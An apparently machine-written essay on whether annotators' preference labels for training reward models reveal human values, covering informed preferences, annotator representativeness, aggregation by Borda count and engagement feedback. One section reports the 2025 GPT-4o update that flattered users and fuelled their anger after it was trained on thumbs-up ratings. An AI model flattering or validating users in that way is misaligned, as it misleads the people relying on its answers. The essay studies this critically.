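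Hiring experts should reduce satisficing because they are better able to judge the answers, and high pay may motivate them. A lawyer can notice that a confident answer cites the wrong statute, so they have less need to rely on its tone. But expertise improves judgments of accuracy more than it improves evidence about values. For example, a lawyer has no special authority on whether a novelist should hear the truth about their book.

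Some people may also like longer or more confident answers for good reasons. A longer answer often contains more information, and someone in an emergency may want clear instructions without a list of doubts. In the PRISM ratings, length had less effect on scores among people who had asked for shorter answers, so at least part of its effect matched what people said they wanted.

Researchers could test whether annotators value length and confidence in themselves, or use them as shortcuts for judging quality, by telling annotators more about the answers. If people pick a long answer because they expect it to be more informative, they should stop preferring it when they learn that the extra paragraphs repeat the first. If they pick a confident answer because they assume it is accurate, marking its errors should change their minds. Someone who still prefers the confident answer after seeing the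 errors has shown a preference for confidence itself.

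## Whether a preference between answers identifies a value

If an annotator reads both answers carefully, gives their own judgment and would make the same choice tomorrow, the label records a real preference. But a researcher who wants to learn about the annotator's values still has to find out why they prefer that answer.

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. They decided to check for definitions only after noticing how few papers gave one. They found the papers by following citations of four influential works, including those by Bai and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues, so their result mainly describes research that builds on RLHF.

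The instructions given to annotators can also blur the distinction between preferences and values. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues told people to rank answers by how well they matched their "personal preferences, values, and interests". An annotator could follow this instruction equally well by ranking an answer first because it mentions their hobby or because it fits their principles.

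### Preferences that do not match values

In the 1977 essay "Rational Fools", Amartya Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. A person acts from sympathy if they try to stop torture because hearing about it makes them feel ill, and from commitment if it does not affect how they feel but they try to stop it because they think it is wrong. Stopping the torture makes the sympathetic person feel better, but commitment can lead people to choose something they expect to leave them worse off. Sen objected that economists used a single ranking to represent a person's interests, their idea of what should be done and their actual choices, although these can differ.

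*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits Sen's objection. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy an AI model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Some of those users might still oppose such a model after considering the law and the writers' interests. If an annotator would have enjoyed a story but rejects it because they think copying it is wrong, the label is good evidence of a value but poor evidence of what they enjoy. Labels can therefore reflect values even when annotators act from commitment, but a researcher has to know whether the annotator ranked the answers by what they enjoy or by what they think is right.

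People can also adapt their preferences to what they can get. The philosopher Jon Elster discussed this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. A patient whose doctors never had time for questions might come to prefer medical answers that give instructions without explaining them. Repeating the comparison would not reveal a problem, because the patient's preference is stable. But the preference may reflect the care the patient received more than how much they value understanding their own health.

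People also have preferences they wish they did not have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A novelist may enjoy flattery but wish they didn't, so their choice of a flattering answer reflects a preference they would not defend. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that putting a career before relationships looks the same whether the choice comes from ambition or from social pressure.

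Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept, because it conveys only that one option ranks above another. Honesty, health and humour are "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate something. In their model of decisions, people judge the options by several thick concepts, weigh those judgments against each other as far as they can, and then choose. A label records the choice but not the judgments that led to it.

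Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that most RLHF labels express what annotators would want as users. When annotators judge which answer is more helpful or less harmful, they make what the paper calls a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. A vegetarian can judge which of two steaks a chef has cooked better without wanting either. Such judgments can still teach an AI system what people mean by "helpful". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard the preferences that developers collect as information about what people care about, but they object to treating those preferences as what matters in itself.

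### The case for informed preferences

The economist John Harsanyi, who defended a preference-based utilitarianism, addressed some of these problems by distinguishing a person's manifest preferences, which show in their behaviour, from their true preferences. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

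In the earlier example about raw chicken, Ben's manifest preference is for the answer that recommends rinsing it. His true preference is for the answer that advises against rinsing, because he wants to avoid food poisoning and is wrong about how. The view is attractive mainly because correcting Ben's belief brings his preference into line with his own aims, without anyone else deciding what those aims should be. If a researcher refuses to rely on people's preferences even after correcting their mistakes, it is hard to see whose judgment about their values would be better.

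Edelman and colleagues reply that the theory of preferences does not determine what counts as full information, so somebody has to decide on other grounds. Harsanyi himself made such a moral judgment when he excluded preferences based on sadism, envy or malice from his utilitarian calculation. The objection matters little for simple corrections, since almost anyone would want to know that an answer contains an invented statistic. It matters more when people disagree about which facts are relevant. For example, before comparing two answers about eating meat, an annotator could watch film from a slaughterhouse, read about farmers' livelihoods, or do neither.

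Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution and favour giving more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. They do not think information can settle every case. Someone who takes up a new way of life may come to value different things without having been mistaken before. The patient in the earlier example may know exactly what an explanation would contain and still not want one.

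These objections do not undermine the more modest claim that informed preferences are the best available guide to what people value. It would be strange for someone to value frankness if that value never affected their informed choices. But the same informed preference can come from different values, so a researcher needs to observe enough different choices to tell those values apart.

### Three reasons for the same pick

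Suppose a user asks an AI assistant whether the jokes in a wedding speech are funny. One answer says politely, in two sentences, that most of them fall flat. The other praises the jokes insincerely for five paragraphs and mocks the user's grammar. Three annotators submit identical labels preferring the short answer, Hana because it is honest, Bruno because it is brief and Priya because it is polite.

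Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators who value different things can be equally likely to pick the same answer. Suppose a short answer is honest, brief and polite, a long one is none of these, and each annotator scores an answer by adding up weights for the qualities it has. Hana gives honesty a weight of 2 and the other qualities 0, Bruno gives the 2 to brevity, and Priya gives it to politeness. All three score the short answer 2 points higher, so the model predicts that each will pick it 88% of the time. The same is true of an annotator who gives each quality a weight of two-thirds. Thousands more labels on pairs like this would give a more precise estimate of the score gap but wouldn't show which qualities produced it.

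Two further comparisons would separate the annotators. The table shows how often each would pick the first answer.

| First answer | Second answer | Hana (honesty) | Bruno (brevity) | Priya (politeness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, short, polite | Flattering, long, rude | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Honest, long, rude | Flattering, short, polite | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Honest, short, rude | Honest, long, polite | 50% | 88% | 12% |

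If a researcher initially considers honesty, brevity and politeness equally likely motives, a labeler's choice of the first answer in the top row leaves each at 33%. Choosing the long, rude but honest answer in the middle row raises the probability that honesty was the motive to 79%. The choice in the bottom row distinguishes brevity from politeness.

Ordinary datasets seldom contain such comparisons. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, note that options typically differ in many ways at once, which makes it unclear what drove a choice. Capable AI models tend to write answers that are accurate, clear and polite all at once, and rarely produce an honest but rude answer unless asked. Even when a suitable pair exists, the annotator whose motive is in doubt may never see it. Researchers can also ask annotators which qualities mattered. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*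 illustrates this approach with choices between mushrooms that differ in colour, shape and weight.

A developer cannot collect every possible comparison. Even if answers differed only in whether they had each of ten qualities, there would be 1,024 kinds of answer and more than 500,000 pairs to compare. Somebody has to select the pairs, and Edelman and colleagues argue that this already requires a theory of value. To find out whether people value integrity, a researcher might ask them to choose between truth and kindness, or between keeping a promise and giving in to pressure. The researcher would have to understand integrity to know that these choices bear on it.

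Cronbach and Meehl thought every construct needed a theory, so this dependence on theory doesn't invalidate the inference, but it limits what a researcher can discover. Someone who separates honesty from brevity and politeness can't tell whether labelers also care about the user's dignity if every honest answer respects it. Identifying honesty also doesn't fully explain Hana's choice, because she may think people deserve the truth or may only want to spare the user embarrassment at the wedding. Asking her to judge answers about a speech the user has already given would help distinguish these motives.

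### What AI models infer when values and style go together

If choices fit two explanations equally well, anyone who predicts further choices has to favour one on other grounds. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues tested which explanation AI models favour. They took 11 "deep values" from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, and combined them with 20 pairs of "shallow preferences", such as formal or informal language.

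Each test began with 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one test, the user always chose a legal assistant that avoided harm and gave frequent updates, and rejected one that corrected past errors and gave few updates. The researchers then swapped the styles and had an AI model predict whether the user would choose an assistant that avoided harm but gave few updates, or one that corrected errors and gave frequent updates. The benchmark score is the share of predictions that followed the value (here, avoiding harm) rather than the style (frequent updates).

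The researchers ran three studies with crowdworkers to check their materials. In one, 28 people rated whether two options differed in deep values or shallow preferences. Their non-neutral ratings matched the researchers' categories 70% of the time. The match was 91% for the materials in the final benchmark, but the researchers had used these same ratings to help select the shallow preferences. In another study, people who knew which value a user favoured predicted the intended choice in 91% of trials. In the third, people matched the assistants to their intended combinations of value and style 98% of the time.

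Nine models released in 2024 and 2025 followed the value in 30% of predictions on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Every model scored below 50%, and seeing 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. The average rose to 33% when the researchers told the models to generalise from the deep value, and fell to 25% when they asked for step-by-step reasoning. Models did best on respect for tradition, at 51%.

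These results show a strong tendency in those models, but they do not show that the predictions were mistaken. Every choice the user had made fitted both the value and the style, so the evidence did not favour either. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always reasonable to predict that the user will choose according to the value. The crowdworkers who predicted choices knew the user's value in advance, so their 91% does not show that people would have inferred the value from the choices.

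The wording also sometimes connected the style to the value. In a published test example about legal assistants, one description included the claim that regular updates "may help anticipate and prevent any potential issues", so a user who wanted to avoid harm could have had a good reason to want them.

The models read the choices in a prompt rather than training on them, so the experiment does not measure what a reward model would learn. It does show the danger of relying on a model to infer why annotators chose an answer. If the honest answers in a dataset are also formal, a model may favour formality even though the annotators wanted honesty.

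### Looking for values in finished datasets

Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to identify the values in an existing preference dataset, HH-RLHF. In *Value Imprint*, they drew up seven groups of values from academic literature, mainly in philosophy and ethics. Five researchers then assigned one group to each of 6,501 items from the dataset. They put 37% of the items under information seeking and 31% under wisdom and knowledge, but only 3% under justice and human or animal rights. Obi and colleagues concluded that the dataset underrepresents values that support social and civic life.

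The examples suggest that the categories mostly describe what a conversation is about. The coders classed a question about where to get a flu vaccination as information seeking, and a conversation in which the assistant advised a user against robbing a dentist as duty and accountability. A person who picks the better of two answers about flu vaccinations does not necessarily value information more than justice, because the choice did not involve justice.

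A comparison of chosen and rejected answers supports this reading. Obi and colleagues trained a language model on their codes and used it to classify the whole dataset. It assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84% of the chosen answers and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of each. If the codes captured what annotators were choosing between, these percentages should differ between chosen and rejected answers.

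The classifier may also have missed many of the answers, because it processed at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) reports that prompts in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF average 186 tokens. If the classifier started from the beginning, it would often have stopped before the final answer, which is the only part that differs between a chosen item and its rejected counterpart.

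Obi and colleagues did not use anyone's preferences for the other two datasets in the audit. In OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, they classified the first answer in each pair, whether or not annotators had preferred it. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM had only one output for each instruction. The coders applied the same list of values consistently in a trial on 200 items (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this does not show that the annotators had those values in mind. Even so, *Labels have Human Values* (2026) uses the codes to link preference pairs to categories of human values.

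UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, had no human annotators whose values an audit could find. Cui and colleagues collected four answers to each of about 64,000 instructions and had OpenAI's GPT-4 score them for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They nevertheless wrote that preference data, given enough of it, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators". A reward model they trained only on GPT-4's scores predicted human choices in four other datasets 67% of the time on average. The scores therefore resemble human judgments to some extent, although no human made them.

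*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, examines a version of UltraFeedback that reduces these scores to one chosen and one rejected answer. On 500 random pairs, two general-purpose automated scorers agreed with the labels 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a third, trained to judge safety, agreed 45.2% of the time. According to the study, this suggests that the labels favour helpfulness over safety.

That may be right, but 45.2% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and safety was not among GPT-4's four criteria. Many random pairs probably raise no safety issue, so the safety scorer's ranking of those answers would mean little. A better test would use pairs in which the more helpful answer was clearly more dangerous, though it would still reveal a priority in GPT-4's scoring rather than one that people had expressed.

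In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) tried to recover the reasons for people's choices. They used GPT-4o to suggest why the voter had preferred the winning answer in each of 18,319 votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). After they merged similar suggestions and dropped rare ones, 21 categories covered more than 89% of the distinct reasons. The most common suggested reasons were clarity (48% of votes), thoroughness (39%) and accuracy (29%).

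To check these reasons, Vodrahalli and colleagues showed 50 other people the questions and answers, told them which answer had won and asked them to select possible reasons from a list. They selected GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time. This shows the reasons were plausible, but nobody asked the original voters. GPT-4o would produce the same explanation for Hana, Bruno and Priya, because it would be given the same two answers and the same winner each time. Most of the common categories are qualities of good writing, which people may want for many different purposes.

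In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues relied less on categories chosen in advance. They applied sparse autoencoders, which find recurring features in data, to seven preference datasets. Their method separates the preferences a dataset can measure, given the answers it contains, from those its annotators express.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that Reddit users favoured jokes and informality, while annotators for HH-RLHF and PRISM disfavoured them. Arena users tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. These findings identify which features people preferred, but not the values behind those preferences. Someone may enjoy jokes on Reddit and dislike them in a medical answer without any change in values. A person who votes against a refusal may value free access to information, or may think the assistant has misunderstood a harmless request.

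Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale set a stricter standard when they sorted PRISM participants' written wishes for AI into categories. Their instructions to a language model that helped with the coding included the rule "Do not infer values; code only with explicit evidence." Although the researchers chose the categories, participants who asked for truthfulness had named that value themselves. A coder who sees only two answers and which one an annotator picked cannot assign a value under that rule, because the annotator has not named one.

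## Whether annotators speak for people in general

Even if labels show what a group of annotators values, more evidence is needed to show that other people value the same things. A developer who describes the labels as data on "human values" is making a claim about billions of people who never saw the task. Pollsters make a similar inference when they estimate a country's opinion from a few thousand interviews, and they have learned where it tends to go wrong.

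### Who could be asked, who was asked and who answered

Survey researchers trace such mistakes with a framework called total survey error, which separates errors of measurement from errors of representation (*Big data, big problems*, 2021). Misunderstood questions cause measurement errors, as do instructions that change what annotators pick. Representation errors concern who took part.

*TED-On* (2019), which adapts the framework to data from online platforms, describes how representation errors arise. Researchers start from a list of people they could ask, such as a telephone directory. If the list leaves out part of the population, this causes coverage error. They then ask only some of the people on the list, which adds sampling error. If the people who decline differ from those who answer, this causes nonresponse error.

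A large sample does not make up for a sampling list that leaves out part of the population. *balance* (2023), a paper about software for weighting surveys, describes a magazine's election poll that sampled 10 million people and still got the result wrong. This was the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll, which predicted that Franklin Roosevelt would lose. The magazine took much of its sample from telephone directories and car registrations, at a time when many poorer voters had neither a telephone nor a car.

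OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT from freelancers on Upwork and workers supplied by Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Its screening probably favoured candidates whose views were closer to its researchers' own. It hired about 40, according to *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), and only 19 answered a voluntary survey about themselves.

Ouyang and colleagues report that 22% of the respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which probably means four, four and three people. About three-quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and 89% had a university degree. Ten described themselves as Southeast Asian, but the form had no option for South Asians, so some of the Bangladeshis may have chosen Southeast Asian as the closest option. These figures are old, and OpenAI's current annotators may be quite different. Its earlier annotators also varied between projects.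 *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes a group that was more likely to be White and American.

For PRISM, Kirk and colleagues recruited UK and US samples matched to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, although some skew remained. Zhang and colleagues count 473 people in the balanced part of these samples. Elsewhere, Kirk and colleagues ran 33 separate national studies, with quotas that reserved a similar number of participant places for each world region. This helps researchers compare regions, but the sample does not represent the world's population because the quotas ignore how many people live in each region. All the participants spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the group as a whole leaned White, Western and educated.

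For the Community Alignment project, YouGov matched 15,000 survey respondents to each country's adults by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. A separate group of 3,603 annotators, who came from a labelling company, produced the dataset. Zhang and colleagues wanted the annotators to resemble each country's users of generative AI, who differ from its adult population as a whole.

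The company could usually invite the right mix of people, but a different mix completed the work. Annotators over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. Everyone needed some English to read the instructions and explain their choices. Removing more than 350 people who failed quality checks may have changed the mix again.

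Zhang and colleagues then recruited a second wave and selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. The share of men in the Indian group fell from 69% to 54%. Education barely changed, because they did not balance for it. In the United States, 42% of all annotators had at least some graduate education, compared with 41% of the balanced subset. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

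### What a representative sample repairs

If the groups in a sample have the wrong proportions, researchers can often correct this by weighting. Suppose that 70% of people under 35 and 40% of older people prefer frank advice, and that each group makes up half the population. Then 55% of the population prefers frank advice, but a pool of annotators that is three-quarters under 35 would give 62.5%. Counting each older annotator three times brings the estimate back to 55%.

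Weighting works only if the older annotators judge advice as other older people do, and older people who do paid tasks online may not. Weighting also cannot make up for a missing group, such as people over 65 in a pool that has none.

To test how much the choice of annotators matters, Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different groups of PRISM participants select the AI model they rated highest, then measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of 10 chose badly more often than groups of 100. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. When 100 white Americans chose, the model appeared to suit the whole population better on average than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose, but it suited non-white people less well.

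A balanced group of annotators can still produce an unbalanced set of labels if some people label much more than others. The median Community Alignment annotator completed 26 conversations, but the most active completed 249. The problem is more serious when a few people supply most of the data, as they did early on for HH-RLHF. Suppose half the public always prefers frank answers and the other half always prefers reassuring ones. If 20 randomly chosen people provide 500 labels each, the estimated share who prefer frankness has a standard error of 11 percentage points. If 10,000 people provide one label each, the standard error is 0.5 points.

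Like the annotators, the conversations they label are a sample. Only about 1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model asked for a moral judgment, so even a perfectly representative group of annotators would have revealed little about the public's moral views. In PRISM, the model Zephyr-7B ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not when participants could talk about anything they liked.

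Representative sampling does not correct measurement errors. If guidelines require annotators to favour criticism, a national sample will comply just as a few freelancers would. If most people in a country wrongly believe that rinsing chicken makes it safer, most of a representative sample will believe it too.

### Why more labels can make things worse

Suppose 45% of people prefer answer A and 55% prefer answer B, but the task biases everyone towards A, perhaps because A is longer and annotators are in a hurry. This bias raises A's share of the labels by ten percentage points.

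With 100 labels, a researcher would find that about 55% favour A, with a standard error of 5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 65% and nearly include the true share. With 10,000 labels, the estimate would still be about 55%, but the standard error would be 0.5 points and the interval would run from 54% to 56%. The researcher would then be almost certain that most people prefer A, which is false.

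A confidence interval covers only the error that comes from drawing people at random. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) demonstrates the danger with large surveys about COVID-19 vaccination, and uses a formula that covers errors from every source:

total error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n is the number of people who answered, and σ is how much people's true answers vary. The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. On average, ρ is zero in a random sample.

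In a country of 250 million adults who are evenly split about frank advice, σ is 0.5. If 2,500 of them become annotators, the square root is about 316. A correlation of 0.0006 between liking frankness and becoming an annotator would then produce an error of 0.0006 × 316 × 0.5, or about 9.5 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a weak tendency from the annotators' demographics. Random selection is valuable because it is the most dependable way to keep the correlation close to zero.

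### Why annotators disagree

Anyone who wants to speak for a population also has to interpret the disagreements within it. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotators, and distinguishes systematic from random variation.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind Community Alignment, looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets of roughly 10,000 pairs of answers each. Four people had judged each pair in MultiPref, and three to five in HelpSteer2. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if people favoured different answers and at least one person's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs diverged in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

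They then read samples of the diverging pairs and recorded what seemed to have divided people. The table shows some of the most common sources of disagreement. The percentages overlap because one pair can have several sources.

| Apparent source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request that can mean several things | 20% | 22% |
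| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing a request | 20% | 0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than mistakes. But they inferred the causes without asking the annotators. Two answers can differ in length even when people disagreed about them for another reason. Three of the researchers independently sorted the same pairs and agreed only moderately, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

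Some of the disagreement could also come from annotators answering inconsistently. If all four annotators shared a preference but each went against it 13% of the time, at least one of them would dissent on about 43% of pairs. That 13% rate would be enough to explain how often survey respondents change their answers to a repeated question. Pairs on which people *strongly* favoured opposite answers are better evidence of real differences. These made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2.

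Even if the interpretation is right, most of these differences concern style. Someone who wants a shorter answer about necklaces may have the same values as someone who wants a longer one. Disagreements about refusals, such as whether an assistant should discuss how to physically discipline a pet, are more likely to involve values.

Both kinds of disagreement tend to be hard to detect in the scores of standard reward models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. Its scores for the two answers differed by 1.57 points on average when nobody rejected the majority's choice, and by 1.34 points when people strongly favoured opposite answers. The model's scores alone would therefore give little indication that those answers had divided people.

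### The same word for different things

People can also disagree because they are answering different questions. A measurement has *measurement invariance* if people who are alike in what it is supposed to measure give the same answers, whatever group they belong to. A bathroom scale has this property if it gives the same reading for any two people of equal weight.

Annotators may interpret the word "helpful" differently. Suppose a user has just lost their job. One answer explains the rules for unemployment benefits, another is kind and encouraging, and a third lists the calls to make tomorrow morning. Annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, kind or practical will each pick a different answer, even if they agree on which answer is the most informative, which is the kindest and which is the most practical.

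Differences in how people read the word "helpful" can make two countries seem to have different values. Suppose everybody in both countries agrees that answer A is more informative and answer B is kinder. In the first country, 80% of people read "helpful" as "informative" and the rest read it as "kind". In the second, only 40% read it as "informative". A will get 80% of the labels in the first country and 40% in the second. Even with perfectly representative samples, a researcher might conclude that the first country cares more about information, although the labels show only how people use a word.

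Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the remedy depends on why annotators disagree. A developer might personalise the assistant if people want different things, but should rewrite the question if they understand it differently. To detect differences in understanding, researchers test whether people from different groups who answer related questions alike still answer one question differently.

### What a reward model does with a divided public

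Labels usually reach a reward model without any information about who gave them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a standard Bradley–Terry model trained on labels pooled from different people ranks answers by *Borda count*, a rule from voting theory, if it has unlimited data and every pair of answers is compared equally often. An answer's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other answers.

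With only two answers, the rule is majority vote. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to 60% of people, and B is worth 10 points more than A to the other 40%. The labels favour A by 60 to 40, so the reward model gives A the higher score. But if B were chosen instead, people would on average lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points and gain 0.4 × 10 = 4 points, a net gain of 3.4 points per person.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for their studies. If users choose the answers they prefer, the assistant learns to leave the grants out. This saves most students a little time but could deprive poorer students of their chance to go to college.

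With three or more answers, the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose a novelist asks for advice and annotators compare a frank answer, a mixed answer with both criticism and praise, and a reassuring one. From best to worst, 60% of people rank them frank, mixed, reassuring. The other 40% rank them mixed, reassuring, frank.

| Answer | Preferred to frank | Preferred to mixed | Preferred to reassuring | Borda count |
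|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mixed | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Reassuring | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The mixed answer gets the highest score, although 60% of people prefer the frank one. That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the mixed answer last. But without the reassuring answer, the frank one would have won by 60 to 40. The ranking depends on which other answers annotators saw, so it is not a pure measure of what the public values.

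The rule can also reward dishonesty. If everyone in the 60% pretended to prefer the reassuring answer to the mixed one, the mixed answer's count would fall to 40% and the frank answer would win. Few paid annotators would bother, but users who cared about a political question might.

No algorithm can solve the problem of intensity using such comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons are not always enough to rank answers by their average value to people. This is because the labels would be the same if the 60% had the strong preference and the 40% had the slight one.

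Ratings preserve some of this information, and a model that learns to predict ratings will estimate their average. PRISM collected ratings partly for this reason. But one person's 90 may mean the same as another's 70, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that ratings are harder to compare between people than rankings. Giving more weight to intense preferences is also not always desirable. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

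The theorem applies to any unrecorded influence on the labels, including which question the annotators answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on the two parts of HH-RLHF and tested them on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, and the one trained on harmlessness labels did so 3.7% of the time. For a model trained on both parts, the figure was 25.1%. That result comes from mixing answers to two questions and does not measure the annotators' view of how to balance helpfulness against safety.

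### When a common signal exists

The usual defence of pooling is that individual errors cancel out, leaving what people have in common. This is true for many tasks. If each annotator has a 70% chance of spotting which of two answers contains a calculation error, and they judge independently, the majority of 5 annotators will be right 84% of the time and the majority of 25 will be right 98% of the time. But if a shared misconception lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority of 25 will be right only about 15% of the time.

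Ghafouri and colleagues argue that pooling answers recovers a common signal when annotators understand the question the same way, they have stable views, and the task does not distort their answers. They think many comparisons between a clearly better answer and a clearly worse one meet these conditions. Examples might be checking whether a summary matches an article or whether a recipe leaves out a step. Such tasks often don't need a representative sample, and a few experts may do better than a cross-section of the public.

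Pooling can work even if people don't want exactly the same thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their average value if individuals' values are spread in the same way around each answer's average. That condition could roughly hold for two explanations of photosynthesis that differ mainly in clarity. It fails for the Pell Grant answer, which matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

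Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue that diverse annotators can improve an assistant even if each is one-sided, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. An annotator who has lived on unemployment benefits may see that a confident answer about them is wrong. But if that person is outvoted nine to one, a reward model trained on the majority's choice will learn to favor the wrong answer. Diversity helps only if the method of combining labels gives weight to rare, well-informed objections.

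Some questions have no common answer. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes tasks with one true label for everybody from tasks where each person has their own. Whether a novelist should hear harsh criticism is probably closer to the second kind. PRISM's American participants also had no shared favourite among the AI models. The most popular model was the top choice only 45% of the time when people saw it beside up to three others, though that is well above the 25% expected by chance with four models. For questions like these, the finding is the share of people who prefer each answer, which reporting only the most popular answer would hide.

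## Which tests and designs make labels better evidence

Even in a representative sample, people can pick answers out of haste or a mistaken belief. Researchers can check for this by comparing labels with something outside the labelling task, such as whether people later regretted following advice they had approved. They can also redesign the task so that each choice has fewer possible explanations.

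### Thumbs-up data and the flattering GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response, which it later described as "the wrong call".

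The user test and the new reward both relied heavily on whether people approved of answers at the time, so the test was unlikely to reveal that their approval was misleading. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It is unclear from the episode how much harm the ratings did by themselves, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and its diagnosis was preliminary.

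In some respects, a user's rating is better evidence than a paid label. Users ask questions they care about, know their own circumstances and have no reviewer to please. A novelist asking for feedback on a draft knows whether they want to improve it or feel better about it. But nobody pays users to read the whole answer or check its facts, and they may enjoy flattery that a paid annotator would find off-putting.

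Users also decide when to leave a rating. Suppose a flattering answer and a frank one each go to 10,000 people and satisfy the same share of them. If 3% of the people who get the flattering answer click thumbs-up, but only 1% of those who get the frank one do, the flattering answer gets 300 approvals and the frank one gets 100. Paid annotators avoid this problem because they have to label every comparison.

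### What people click on and what they want

Social media companies rank posts by predicting what users will do, such as reply to a post or linger on it. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's algorithm, which worked this way, showed people posts they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and, for each post, asked whether the user wanted to see posts like it.

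Milli and colleagues found that people rated the posts selected by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than the most recent posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. But people rated the political posts it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political posts among the most recent ones. The algorithm's selections also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to whether people wanted the political posts it chose.

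These differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. People's stated wishes are not a neutral standard either. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by these wishes, hostility fell towards the reader's own political side but stayed about the same towards the other.

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared people's behaviour on the same platform, now called X, with their values. They measured how strongly each of 715 US users, recruited in 2024, held 19 basic values, and used a language model to measure how often posts expressed those values. The values in posts from accounts that people followed matched their own to some extent, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical,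 and 0 that they were unrelated). The values that the algorithm promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with people's own.

The match also depended on what people did with a post:

| Action | Correlation with own values, Democrats | Correlation with own values, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Liking | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Replying | −0.07 | 0.06 |

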